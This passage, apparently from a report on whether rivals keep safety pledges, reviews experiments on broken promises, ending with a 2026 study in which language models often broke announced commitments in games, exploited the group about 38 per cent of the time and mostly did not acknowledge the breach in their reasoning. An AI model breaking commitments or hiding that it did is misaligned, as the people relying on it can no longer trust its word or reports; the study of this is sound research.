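| Cooperated when messages were impossible | 26% | 21% |

The chance to send messages made individuals more cooperative, but it had no significant effect on teams. Teams promised to cooperate 78 per cent of the time but did so only 26 per cent of the time, so they kept at most a third of their promises. In the earlier race with pledges, at a disaster probability of 70 per cent, keeping a pledge gave a higher payoff than breaking it only if at least 81 per cent of the rivals that pledged were honest.

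In their chats, the teams usually decided first whether to cooperate and then wrote a message to suit. Some members expressed guilt about a false promise, but their partners supported the selfish choice. This is a reason to doubt that a company will keep a pledge merely because its leaders would feel bad about breaking it. But the teams were pairs of anonymous students, whereas a company has a reputation and employees who might reveal the deception, and the players were not racing each other.

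People honoured agreements more often in a contest where any breach was visible. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) let pairs of students settle a contest for a prize of 100 by tossing a coin. The loser could accept the result and get nothing, or reject it and spend money to fight for the prize. Fighting was worth 25 on average if both sides spent optimally, so in theory losers should always reject the result. They accepted it 58 per cent of the time when the coin toss was compulsory and 61 per cent when it was free and voluntary.

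When each player had to pay 5 to use the coin, losers accepted the result 78 per cent of the time. The fee probably kept out people who didn't intend to accept a loss, since they gained nothing by agreeing to the toss and then openly rejecting the result. A fee could not do this in the earlier model of pledges, where a deceiver gained from a false pledge. The fee also discouraged so many pairs from using the coin that pairs avoided a fight only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent when the toss was free and voluntary. Each pair played 30 rounds together, so a loser could also accept in the hope that the other player would do the same next time, which isn't possible in a race for one decisive prize.

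*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models would keep public commitments in six single-round games, including one in which players contribute to a common pool. Each model saw its own and the other players' announcements, then chose in private. On average, the models did not do what they had announced in 56.6 per cent of cases.

That figure overstates how often the models cheated, because some departures from their announcements helped the group or did it no harm. When a model could gain at the group's expense, as a developer does by secretly cutting safety, it did so 38 per cent of the time on average. When most models broke an announcement, they usually did not acknowledge it in their written reasoning.

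The experimenters chose the announcements and instructed each model to maximise its own result. There was no penalty and no later round in which others could respond. A model may therefore have treated the announcement as a fact about the game instead of a promise it had made. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break their own too, but they left testing this to later work.
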